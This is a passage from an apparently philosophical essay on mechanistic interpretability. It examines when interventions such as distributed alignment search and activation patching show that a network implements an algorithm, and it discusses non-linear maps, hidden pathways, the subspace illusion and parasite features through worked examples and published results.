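To intervene on the re-described variables, we translate each setting into changes to the circuit. Suppose we set B1 to 1 and leave B2 at its ordinary value, XNOR(X3, X4). The reverse map gives D1 = 1 and D2 = XNOR(1, B2), which equals B2. So we set D1 to 1 and replace the formula for D2 with XNOR(X3, X4). The other settings work the same way.

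| Setting in the algorithm | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 to 1 | 1 | XNOR(X3, X4) |
| B1 to 0 | 0 | the opposite of XNOR(X3, X4) |
| B2 to 1 | as usual | the same value as D1 |
| B2 to 0 | as usual | the opposite of D1 |

(Geiger and colleagues print the replacements in the first row as the way to set B1 to 0, which seems to be a slip. With those replacements, the circuit answers "yes" when the second pair matches, whereas the algorithm answers "no" if B1 is 0 and B2 is 1.)

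If we set both variables, the second operation has to preserve the result of the first. For example, if we set B2 to 0 and then B1 to 1, D2 has to be 0 whatever the inputs are, because making it depend on X3 and X4 again would undo the change to B2. With this adjustment, the order of the two operations doesn't matter, and every intervention has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

The first relation is a cause of the answer under one description but not the other. Setting D1 by itself never changes C, so the relation is not a cause in the circuit's own variables. It is a cause in the re-described variables, because setting B1 changes C.

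The second description's intervention on B1 also changes D2, but that isn't enough reason to reject the description. The intervention looks fat-handed in terms of the Ds, and an intervention on D1 looks fat-handed in terms of the Bs. If we change D1 and hold D2 fixed, B2 changes, because B2 is XNOR(D1, D2). In terms of the re-described variables, we have changed both relations at once, and their effects on the answer have cancelled out. Woodward's conditions specify which variables an experimenter should control for once she has chosen a set of variables, but not whether she should choose the Bs or the Ds.

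### Several algorithms for one network

Non-uniqueness also occurs outside the examples that philosophers have designed. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe this as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits. Non-uniqueness affects both researchers who begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network and those who begin with important components and try to interpret them.

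Some of this variety is harmless. The small network fits both the algorithm with B1 and B2 and a simpler one that computes B1 and then works out the answer in one step. Both can be correct, because the simpler algorithm only leaves out a detail. But the descriptions of the shortcut circuit contradict each other about whether a variable has any effect.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether alignment maps can tell competing algorithms apart when the right one is known. They used a task with six objects, in which the answer is "yes" if the third and fourth objects match and at least one of the other two pairs also matches. One algorithm computes two conditions, "pairs one and two both match" and "pairs two and three both match", and checks whether either is true. The other first computes whether pair two matches and whether at least one of the outer pairs does, and then combines the results.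 The researchers trained one network to use each algorithm, fixing in advance which neurons of the second layer would hold its intermediate variables. These are the scores in that layer:

| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| two conditions | two conditions | perfect | almost perfect |
| two conditions | middle pair first | about 75% | almost perfect |
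| middle pair first | middle pair first | perfect | perfect |
| middle pair first | two conditions | about 65% | perfect |

This is better evidence against unrestricted maps than the results on untrained networks. One could dismiss a high score on an untrained network because the network has no algorithm. Here each network had a known algorithm, and the competing algorithm scored practically the same under the non-linear map.

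Sun and Toneva suggest asking the more limited question of whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then measure how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's.

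They tried the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. On a scale where 1 means that the comparison cannot tell the networks apart, the average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method can therefore detect broad differences between algorithms without anyone having to name the algorithms. But its measure of similarity is linear, so using it means assuming that only linear maps should be allowed.

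### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This excludes the re-description of the shortcut circuit. Suppose the base is (1,1,1,1) and the source is (1,0,1,0). D1 is 1 lower in the source and D2 is the same. Under the algorithm, patching B2 should change the answer from "yes" to "no", so D2 has to fall. If the base is (1,1,1,0) and the source is (1,0,1,1), D1 and D2 differ between the runs exactly as before, but the answer should change from "no" to "yes", so D2 has to rise. The change a linear patch makes depends only on the difference between the two runs, so it must change D2 by the same amount in both cases, and no linear map can make B2 work as the algorithm requires.

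The experiments also support restricting the maps to linear ones. Linear maps distinguished the two algorithms for the six-object task, and in the largest Pythia model they scored close to perfect only after the model had learned the task. A plausible reason is that each neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so any feature that a weighted sum can recover is available to the next layer without further computation.

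But this only gives a reason to expect that many features are linear, not proof that all are. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks used the direction of the activity vector to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position. No linear map separates the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though some features of these models need several dimensions at once. An experimenter who allows only linear maps would miss any non-linear feature and might conclude that the network doesn't use it.

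Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss what the network uses, and an unrestricted one may find what it doesn't. They are inclined to favour linear maps for the language models, because the linear score rises along with the model's performance, but they admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can contribute part of the solution. (Linear maps can produce false positives in other ways as well.)

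One compromise is to allow more complicated maps but penalise their complexity. The lookup table for the crosswise algorithm needs 240 entries, whereas a rotation of four neurons needs only a few numbers. Researchers tried similar ideas with probes, which are small models trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the network has encoded. Some researchers measured how much a probe could memorise, and others measured the length of its description, but they never agreed on how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justified. Reporting the scores of several kinds of map is still better than reporting only the highest score, as the six-object task shows.

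### Testing the map on new inputs

Another reply is that a map should work on inputs that weren't used to build it, which is a serious problem for lookup tables. In the input (1,2,1,3), both pairs are mismatched, so the usual algorithm predicts "yes". The crosswise algorithm predicts "no", because X1 equals X3 while X2 and X4 differ. The small network outputs ReLU(1 − 0.99 − 1.98) = 0, which means "yes". The rule "H3 and H4 are equal" still classifies the second pair correctly, but a table built from the original sixteen inputs has no entry for this input.

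Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 410-million-parameter model. In their main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they tested on new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the model with random weights. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map still scored fairly well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not, even when the map was non-linear.

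How much a test on new inputs shows depends on how they differ from the training inputs. In the six-object task, the non-linear map fitted the wrong algorithm even on inputs not used in training. Those inputs were random lists of numbers like the training ones, so they tested only whether the map had memorised particular examples. Ruling out the competing algorithm would require inputs on which the two algorithms disagree, but this task has none because the algorithms are logically equivalent.

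Geiger and colleagues think that generalisation is what makes a computational explanation valuable. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by working out two relations and comparing them, we would expect her to compare pairs of arrows too, once she can tell up from down. Huang and colleagues' results on price comparisons support the same connection in language models and show that restricted maps can be useful for prediction. But all their maps were linear, so the results leave open whether a non-linear map that passed the same test would deserve equal trust.

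The shortcut circuit is a harder case for this reply. Its re-description is a short rule, so it still holds on any new input for which D1 and D2 have the right values. We have to change the circuit to distinguish it from one that really uses B1. Suppose further training alters the formula for D1 so that it counts (1,0) as a match. Some answers would change if the circuit used B1 to compute them, but the shortcut circuit's answers all stay the same because it computes D2 separately. Geiger and colleagues therefore hold that a good explanation should also help us predict the effects of further learning. Few interpretability experiments test this.

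### Independent grounds for the feature

Some philosophers would rule out artificial mappings by requiring an independent reason to think that the activity represents the feature. On this view, an experimenter shouldn't say that a network computes "the second pair is the same" until she has such a reason to think that something in the network represents that relation.

This helps only if the grounds are independent of the interventions. Two common requirements are that the activity carries information about the feature and that the system uses this information in the task. The shortcut circuit meets the first, because we can tell from D1 and D2 together whether the second pair matches. The circuit also meets the second if we test for use by setting B2 and observing the answer. Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence, although it means that an operation on the circuit, rather than a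 set of its neurons, carries the feature.

To exclude the circuit, we would have to add a condition that doesn't come from interventions. We might allow only "natural" variables, but then we would have to explain what makes a variable natural, and someone who already doubted that features were real would want that explanation. Or we might require that the representation explain how the system handles new cases, which brings us back to generalisation.

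### Accepting the minimal definition

Geiger and colleagues respond by accepting that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible map makes the two match. They see this as a minimal notion of implementation. It gives an experimenter control over the network in principle, because if she knows the map, she can set any of the algorithm's variables and get the predicted answer. They add that an implementation claim can be true without explaining much, and that a good explanation should also help people predict behaviour they have not observed.

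This avoids the need for a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable maps. However, the control can be trivial, as it is with the lookup table. To make the table, we had to work out the crosswise algorithm's answer for each combination and then find activations that produced it. Anyone who can find activations for "yes" and for "no" can control the answer just as well without the algorithm. A rotation is more useful, because an experimenter can fit it on some combinations and then use it on others without working out their answers first.

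Under the minimal notion, a feature counts as a cause if some map gives it the predicted effects. In a network that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, such a map exists for each of "X1 equals X3" and "X3 equals X4", so both would affect the answer in the same sense. The claim about X1 and X3 would be true, but it would not help predict what the network does with (1,2,1,3).

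## Interventions that give the predicted output by the wrong route

Allowing only linear maps rules out lookup tables, but an experimenter can still get the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't ordinarily use. This can happen with a linear map, or when the experimenter patches single neurons without a map. Sometimes the patch creates activity that no input produces, and this activity switches on a part of the network that is otherwise silent. In other cases, the map combines a direction that detects one property with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

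Such activity is easy to create in the small network. Suppose an experimenter patches only H4, from the source (1,1,0,1) into the base (1,1,1,0). H3 stays at 1 and H4 rises to 1. The map classifies the resulting pattern, (1,1), as "same", but the network treats it as "different". The algorithm predicts "yes", but Y is 0.02 and the answer is "no".

Here the failed prediction at least warns her that something is wrong. There would be no warning if the unnatural state gave the predicted answer. Take the damaged copy, in which no later neuron uses H4, and add one neuron:

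```
M = ReLU(H4 − 1)
```

The second hidden layer now uses H3 + M wherever the intact network uses H3 + H4. On ordinary inputs H4 never exceeds 1, so M is always 0 and the copy behaves as it did before. On the input (1,1,0,0), a patch of (0,1) leaves the answer at "yes", although the algorithm predicts "no". The experimenter might suppose that the signal was too weak and double it to (0,2). M then rises to 1, Y becomes 0.01 and the answer is "no", as predicted. She concludes that the network uses H4 to detect that the second pair is different, but on ordinary runs H4 has no effect.

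M is a hidden pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs never activate but an intervention can. Doubling a signal is mild by the field's standards. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions patching experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

### The subspace illusion

A patch can activate a hidden pathway even without amplification. In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an illusion that can arise from patching activity along a single direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, explain that the illusion needs two directions at right angles. Activity along one distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other direction is dormant: activity along it is the same for every input, but later layers would respond if it changed.

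For example, suppose neuron U is −1 when a pair is the same and +1 when it is different, and no later neuron uses U. Neuron V is 0 on every input, but the answer flips if V rises above 0.5. Patching U from a "different" source into a "same" base has no effect, because nothing depends on U. Patching V has no effect either, because it replaces 0 with 0. Now patch along the direction halfway between them. The two runs differ by 2 in U, and a patch at 45 degrees adds half of that difference to each neuron:

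```
base (U, V)      = (−1, 0)
source (U, V)    = (+1, 0)
patched (U, V)   = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)
```

V is now 1, so the answer flips. The training objective of distributed alignment search (DAS) would favor this direction. But if the experimenter patches U and V together, the state becomes (1,0) and the answer doesn't change. Copying more of the source therefore has less effect, which we wouldn't expect if the pair of neurons carried the feature to the output.

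Makelov and co-authors considered such patches unfaithful because they exploit the null space, the set of changes that later layers ignore. In 2024 Wu and co-authors replied that a genuine representation can also overlap with the null space. The small network illustrates their point. Its second hidden layer responds only to the sum H3 + H4, and an ordinary change from (0,0) to (1,0) is made up of two equal-sized parts:

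```
(1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½)
```

The (½, ½) part raises the sum to 1. The (½, −½) part doesn't change the sum, so it lies in the null space. But this patch only reproduces the normal difference between a matching and a mismatched pair, and nobody would call its effect an illusion.

Wu and co-authors also disputed how often the illusion occurs in practice. Their reply shows that using the null space isn't enough to discredit a patch, but it doesn't justify the patch on U and V, because V doesn't contribute to the answer on any input. To tell the two cases apart, we need to check whether the patch makes the later layers do something they never do on ordinary inputs.

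### When patched activity leaves the natural distribution

The natural distribution is the range of activations that ordinary inputs produce. Grant and colleagues proved that patching individual coordinates will eventually leave this range unless it contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. H3 and H4 can each be 0 or 1, but only three of the four combinations occur, so some patch on a single neuron must produce the fourth.

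The main example is a layer whose natural states fill a circle of radius r. Patching together the first coordinate of the circle's rightmost point, (r,0), and the second coordinate of its top point, (0,r), gives the state (r,r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes always contain the states produced by this kind of patching.

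Patching H3 and H4 together also avoids this problem, since the result is always a state that some input produces. This is a good reason to patch the complete set of neurons that realises a feature. But the proof covers all possible patches, so it doesn't show how many patches in a given experiment leave the natural distribution, or by how far.

Grant and colleagues examined three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One was DAS. Another adds the average difference between two classes of input to a layer's activity. The third uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few components. All three produced states that were further from natural states than natural states were from one another. Grant and colleagues say this alone doesn't make the methods invalid.

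Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim that the experiment is meant to support. If an experimenter writes (0.7, 0.3) into H3 and H4, no input could have produced that state, but the sum is still 1 and the later layers compute exactly what they would for (1,0). The patch is safe evidence for the claim that the answer depends on whether the pair is different, but it would be misleading evidence about how much H3 contributes by itself.

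Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway and so undermines the claim. They give an example small enough to check by hand. A layer with four values, a to d, feeds three neurons, and the network assigns an input to class A if the neurons' total is above 0.

```
N1 = ReLU(0.75·a + 0.25·b + 0.5·d − 0.5)
N2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
N3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)
```

Each class has two natural states. The average class A state minus the average class B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this difference to each B state to turn it into an A.

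| State | (a, b, c, d) | N1 | N2 | N3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the predicted output, and neither creates a natural state. The patch on the second B state works through N1, which the network also uses for one of its natural A states. The patch on the first B state works only through N3, which is silent in all four natural states. An experimenter who checked only the output would judge the two patches equally successful.

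One possible safeguard is to move the patched state back among the natural ones. Between the two natural A states, the point nearest the first patched state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). N3 is inactive there and the total is 0, so the patch no longer succeeds. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the success came from the unnatural part of the patch. But that point is the average of the two natural A states, and the network doesn't assign it to class A. A point between natural states isn't necessarily natural, so this correction could also destroy a genuine effect.

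A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, N3 and a signal from elsewhere in the input both contribute to a third class, C. After the first patch, the network outputs "A" while this signal is weak but switches to "C" once it passes 0.75, rather than the 1.25 needed without the patch. An experimenter who tested the patch only with weak signals would wrongly conclude that it only turned B into A.

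To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a penalty on the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states that have the feature values the patch should produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Grant and colleagues also trained DAS on artificial data with ten classes, using either the penalty alone or the usual objective. The penalty reduced the distance between patched and natural states along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99 per cent. Among 30 trained maps, those with smaller departures from natural states tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on. But they acknowledge that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and they had no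 general way to tell which departures are harmful.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway, so there are no known answers to check a detection method against. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways of their own. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

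The models had an agreement task, continuing phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and a gender task, continuing phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each altered model contained 24 planted units. A unit switched on only if activity in some direction exceeded its highest value on the test prompts, so the units never affected the models' ordinary answers to those prompts.

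Because Liu and Chen controlled the pathways, they could repeat any successful patch with the planted units switched off. If the answer then changed back, the patch had worked by the wrong route, through the planted units.

Liu and Chen planted four kinds of pathway. The first used new, silent units that pushed directly towards an answer. The second drove a single existing neuron, and the third spread the same push over 64 existing neurons. They call these three visible because each can push some neuron outside its normal range. The fourth spread the push over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual.

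A simple example from Grant and colleagues shows how a combination can mislead even when each value is ordinary. Suppose the output is the sign of this score:

```
score = p − q + ½r + ½s
```

On every ordinary input, p equals q, so they cancel out and only r and s affect the score. The base is (1,1,1,1), with a score of 1, and the source is (3,3,−1,−1), with a score of −1. Patching only q from the source into the base gives (1,3,1,1) and changes the score to −1, as if the patch had transferred the property that distinguishes the source. Each of these four values occurs on ordinary inputs, but the combination does not, because p and q never differ. Grant and colleagues think such an exact balance is unlikely in real models, but the example shows why checking one neuron at a time may not be enough.

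#### Distance is a poor guide

Liu and Chen tested whether successful patches that open a hidden pathway land unusually far from the natural states. A measure's score is the probability that it ranks a random wrong-route success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5.

On the gender task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing. One was the distance to the nearest natural state, and the other was the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states. Patches that succeeded by the wrong route were usually closer to natural activity than those that succeeded by the right route. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task. A third measure, which accounts for how natural activity varies in each direction, was sometimes better but was inconsistent across models.

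Liu and Chen suggest that altering activity slightly can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger alteration. If so, the distance between altered and normal activity is a poor guide to whether an intervention used the wrong route. Distance measures also flag many harmless departures from normal activity. In a small artificial network, they had to flag at least 93 per cent of these to catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones.

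#### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

The results for DAS are more worrying because DAS searches for patches that work. Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways and measured how many of its successful patches got more than half their effect from those pathways. The table gives the range across the three visible kinds.

| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
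| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

In GPT-2 small, DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways on the agreement task, where the natural signal was strong. On the gender task it nearly always used them, and 87 to 91 per cent of the patches succeeded. A high IIA therefore provides little evidence about a model's ordinary mechanism if the model contains an easier route. The planted units were designed to have a strong effect, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often DAS goes wrong in unaltered models.

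Liu and Chen also ran DAS without the directions most likely to carry the genuine feature, which were the 32 along which activity varied most and the one DAS had found in the unaltered model. On the gender task in GPT-2 small, DAS still succeeded on 12 to 26 per cent of patches with visible pathways, and every success depended mainly on the planted units. A researcher who didn't know about the pathways could easily have reported that the model represented gender in a second location.

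#### Checking what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own method looks at what the patch does to later layers. It has three steps:

1. Record the normal range of each later neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer.
2. Repeat the patched run while keeping every later neuron within that range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears, as a fraction of its typical preference on ordinary prompts.

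In the damaged copy with the extra neuron, M is 0 on every ordinary run that ends in "no". If we patch in (0,2) but hold M at 0, the answer returns to "yes", which shows that the patch had produced "no" through the hidden pathway. The same test doesn't change the result of a genuine patch in the intact network. After a patch of (1,0) on the input (1,1,0,0), K2 and K4 are both 1, their usual value for that answer, so holding them at that value changes nothing.

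For the visible pathways, the method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model and on both tasks, partly because it is designed to detect the kind of activity that these pathways create. When each neuron stayed within its normal range, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Liu and Chen then moved the whole pattern of later activity towards nearby natural patterns before checking the individual neurons. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but the score was 0.48 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 for gender in GPT-2 small.

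The method examines only neurons at the last position in the prompt, so it would miss a pathway at another position or one that works through attention. The measurements are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, wrong-route successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853. The averages over many configurations are more reliable than any single result.

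The downstream approach can also improve the search. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for producing unnatural activity in later layers. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on those pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. Even with the penalty, restricted DAS relied on the planted pathways for at least 92 per cent of its gender successes. The penalty therefore helps DAS find the genuine route when one is available, but doesn't prevent a false result when that route has been excluded.

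#### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen then applied their detector to unaltered models. They counted a success as suspicious if the part of the effect that depended on unusual later activity was larger than the model's typical preference. For standard methods, including full patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

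Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen excluded the direction from ordinary DAS and only the one direction with the most variation, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task (about 32 per cent) were suspicious. With four directions excluded, 47 of 155 were suspicious, and with 32 excluded, only 2 of 55 were. In the closest comparison, Pythia-6.9B with one direction excluded, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of the successes was suspicious. A success with restricted DAS therefore isn't necessarily false, since the genuine signal may extend beyond the excluded directions.

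Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because they have no planted pathway to confirm them. All the cases involve patches in the same layer, at the last word of the prompt. Later components may have compensated when the detector held neurons within their normal range, which would make the dependence look larger than it was.

The low numbers should be read with similar caution. Liu and Chen ran the same test on successes that they knew had used planted pathways. It caught 80 to 94 per cent of the visible ones, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that kept every neuron within its normal range. The results are therefore good evidence that standard patches on these tasks rarely push individual neurons into unusual activity, but very little evidence about whether they produce unusual combinations of activity across neurons.

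### Parasite features

A patch can mislead even when every part of the route is active on ordinary inputs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues consider a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. The neuron doesn't change the model's outputs, so the subject's gender still has no effect on whether the verb is singular or plural. Yet an alignment map can make gender appear to control the verb.

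Suppose we describe a model's state by two coordinates. The first records gender, and is negative for masculine and positive for feminine. The second records grammatical number, and the model chooses a plural verb if this coordinate is above 0. The base is a sentence about a man, and the source is a sentence about a woman. Both subjects are singular, so the second coordinate is −1 in each case.

If we patch gender alone, the verb stays singular. Now use a map whose main direction lies at 45 degrees, halfway between gender and number. As in the illusion with U and V, the patch adds half the difference in gender to each coordinate. If the gender values are −1 and +1, it adds 1 to both:

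```
(−1, −1) + (1, 1) = (0, 0)
```

Number has moved from −1 to 0, which is exactly the threshold, so the verb doesn't clearly become plural. If the gender values are −3 and +3, the difference is 6 and the patch adds 3:

```
(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)
```

After the patch, number is 2 and the model chooses a plural verb, so it looks as if changing the subject from a man to a woman made the verb plural. A rotation can create a false feature only if the inputs are far enough apart along the detecting direction, compared with their positions along the steering direction.

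A general linear map doesn't need such a wide separation, because it can read along one direction and write along another:

```
patched = base + (read · (source − base)) × write
```

A rotation has to use the same direction for both. With a linear map, we can read gender and write equal amounts to gender and number. The gender values −1 and +1 are now enough:

```
(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)
```

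This map redescribes the state using gender and "number minus gender". The patch changes gender while holding "number minus gender" fixed, so number must change too. A sentence about several women would produce the same resulting state, (1,1), so neither a distance measure nor a test for unusual activity in later layers would show anything unusual. The patch has changed the subject's number, but the experimenter has described it as a change in gender.

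Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates inputs by one property with a direction that steers the output, although the model doesn't use the first to control the second. They prove that an invertible linear map can connect the two directions whenever the inputs in each class lie close enough together along the first. The map can then amplify the difference between the classes without letting the smaller differences within a class change the output.

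The proof covers only the effects of patches. Without an intervention, the model gives singular verbs to singular feminine subjects, so it doesn't fully match the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs". The carry example below is a better test, because the model gets the sums right.

#### A false rule about verbs

Sutter and colleagues tested whether DAS discovers such features in practice, using Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They invented the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, and trained DAS to find it. The map could rotate the activity and then apply a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and the patch replaced one of the two. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others.

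The search worked. There was no single correct next word, so Sutter and colleagues measured how much each patch raised the likelihood of the intended kind of verb relative to the other kind. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best patch with the more flexible map raised this ratio by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map raised it by a factor of about 12 or 13, so using only rotations does not rule out a false result.

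There is a similar connection in Llama 3.1-8B between a review's topic and its sentiment. A suitable patch along the direction that separates food from entertainment multiplied the odds of the target judgement ("positive" over "negative", or the reverse) by about 37, even though the sentences already contained adjectives, such as "impressive" and "terrible", that should have determined the judgement.

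#### A plausible rule about addition

Finding the rule about verbs does little harm because nobody would believe it. Sutter and colleagues' other main case is harder to dismiss because researchers had already proposed the feature. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a 1 into the tens column if the last digits add up to more than 9. In a benchmark for interpretability methods, researchers proposed that a language model might do the same.

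Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. In one test, the base problem is 27 + 64 = 91, which requires a carry, and the source problem is 18 + 11, which does not. Patching "no carry" from the source into the base should change the answer from 91 to 81. Experimenters could not find a carry feature using rotations, but the more flexible map gave the predicted answer in at least 96.6 per cent of tests at its best layer. This looks like strong evidence that the model carries the 1.

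Sutter and colleagues checked this conclusion in three ways. They first mapped the plane formed by the method's two coordinates, by moving prompts to many points in it and recording how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups in this plane, but moving a sum from one group's position to the other's did not change its answer. To change the answer by 10, they had to move the sum in a different direction. For genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

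Removing all activity in the plane lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas removing random planes left it at about 99.1 per cent. So the model barely needs the plane to add correctly. It may still use the plane when nothing has been removed, though, because other components can compensate for a removed part.

The last check was whether the method could also produce effects that make no sense as a carry. Sutter and colleagues trained it to use the same difference between sums to change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Each version succeeded in at least 96.6 per cent of tests, so the high score for 10 is much less impressive than it seemed. The feature found for 10 could still be true, because a method that can find nine false features might also find a true one. But together with the layout of the plane and the small effect of removing it, this result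 makes it more likely that the feature is false.

Sutter and colleagues leave open the possibility that Llama carries a 1, since the model could represent the carry in a non-linear way that their map can't recover. They also define a parasite feature partly informally. Its two directions must be "causally independent", and showing this requires either background knowledge, such as the fact that gender doesn't determine a verb's number in English, or evidence that the directions don't interact in the model. Background knowledge can't show independence for the carry, because carrying a 1 should add 10.

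### Confounds that an experiment can separate

These failures resemble the fat-handed interventions in Baumgartner's argument, but he was concerned with a feature and its realiser, which no experiment can separate. A parasite feature confounds two properties that can vary separately. The patch changes number as well as gender, and number affects the verb by a route that doesn't go through gender. This is ordinary fat-handedness, and an experimenter can test for it by patching gender alone. The verb should change if gender controls it and stay singular if the effect comes from number. The experimenter can also replace both coordinates at once with those from the sentence about a woman. The second coordinate then stays at −1, and the apparent effect of gender disappears.

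Hidden pathways raise a different problem. In the damaged copy with M, the patch of (0,2) satisfies Woodward's conditions for an intervention on H3 and H4. M is downstream of H4, so the effect passes through the activations that the experimenter meant to change. Setting H4 to 2 does change the answer, but she is wrong to infer that H4 affects the answer at the values it normally takes. She can correct this by patching in (0,1), or by holding M at 0 and repeating the original patch.

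Liu and Chen's labels also depend on being able to switch a planted pathway off and leave the rest of the patch as it was. In an unaltered model, this separation may still be difficult in practice, because the experimenter has to find the pathway first. Liu and Chen's failure cases with unusual combinations of ordinary activity show how much a test on single neurons can miss.

How much this matters also depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Liu and Chen point out that unusual downstream activity may be acceptable if the claim is only that a set of directions is sufficient to control behaviour. An experimenter can use the parasite feature to make a model produce plural verbs, as long as she doesn't conclude that the model's verb choice normally depends on whether the subject is a woman.

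## Whether the content of a feature does the causing

Suppose an experimenter has ruled out hidden pathways and parasite features, and knows that a certain direction in a model's activity affects the verb on ordinary inputs. It may still be wrong to say that plurality made the model write "are". The pattern of activations might affect the output only through its numerical values, not through what it represents. Fred Dretske illustrated this worry in 1988 with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of the sounds, and it would have broken if the same sounds had meant something else or nothing.

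So far, "the second pair is the same" has been defined as H3 equals H4. That is a fact about two neurons, but the words seem to be about the objects that the network compares. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a component of a model and for a property of its input. A patch changes the model's internal state, which philosophers call the vehicle of a representation. They call what it represents the content.

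### Content that depends on the world

Imagine two copies of the small network with the same weights, one in a laboratory and one in a factory. In the laboratory, X3 and X4 record the shapes of two toys, with 0 for a cube and 1 for a ball. In the factory, they record whether two valves are open. When X3 and X4 are both 1, H3 and H4 are (0,0) in both copies, and every later neuron also has the same value in both. Yet the pattern seems to represent the shapes of toys in the laboratory and the positions of valves in the factory, a difference that nobody could discover by comparing activations.

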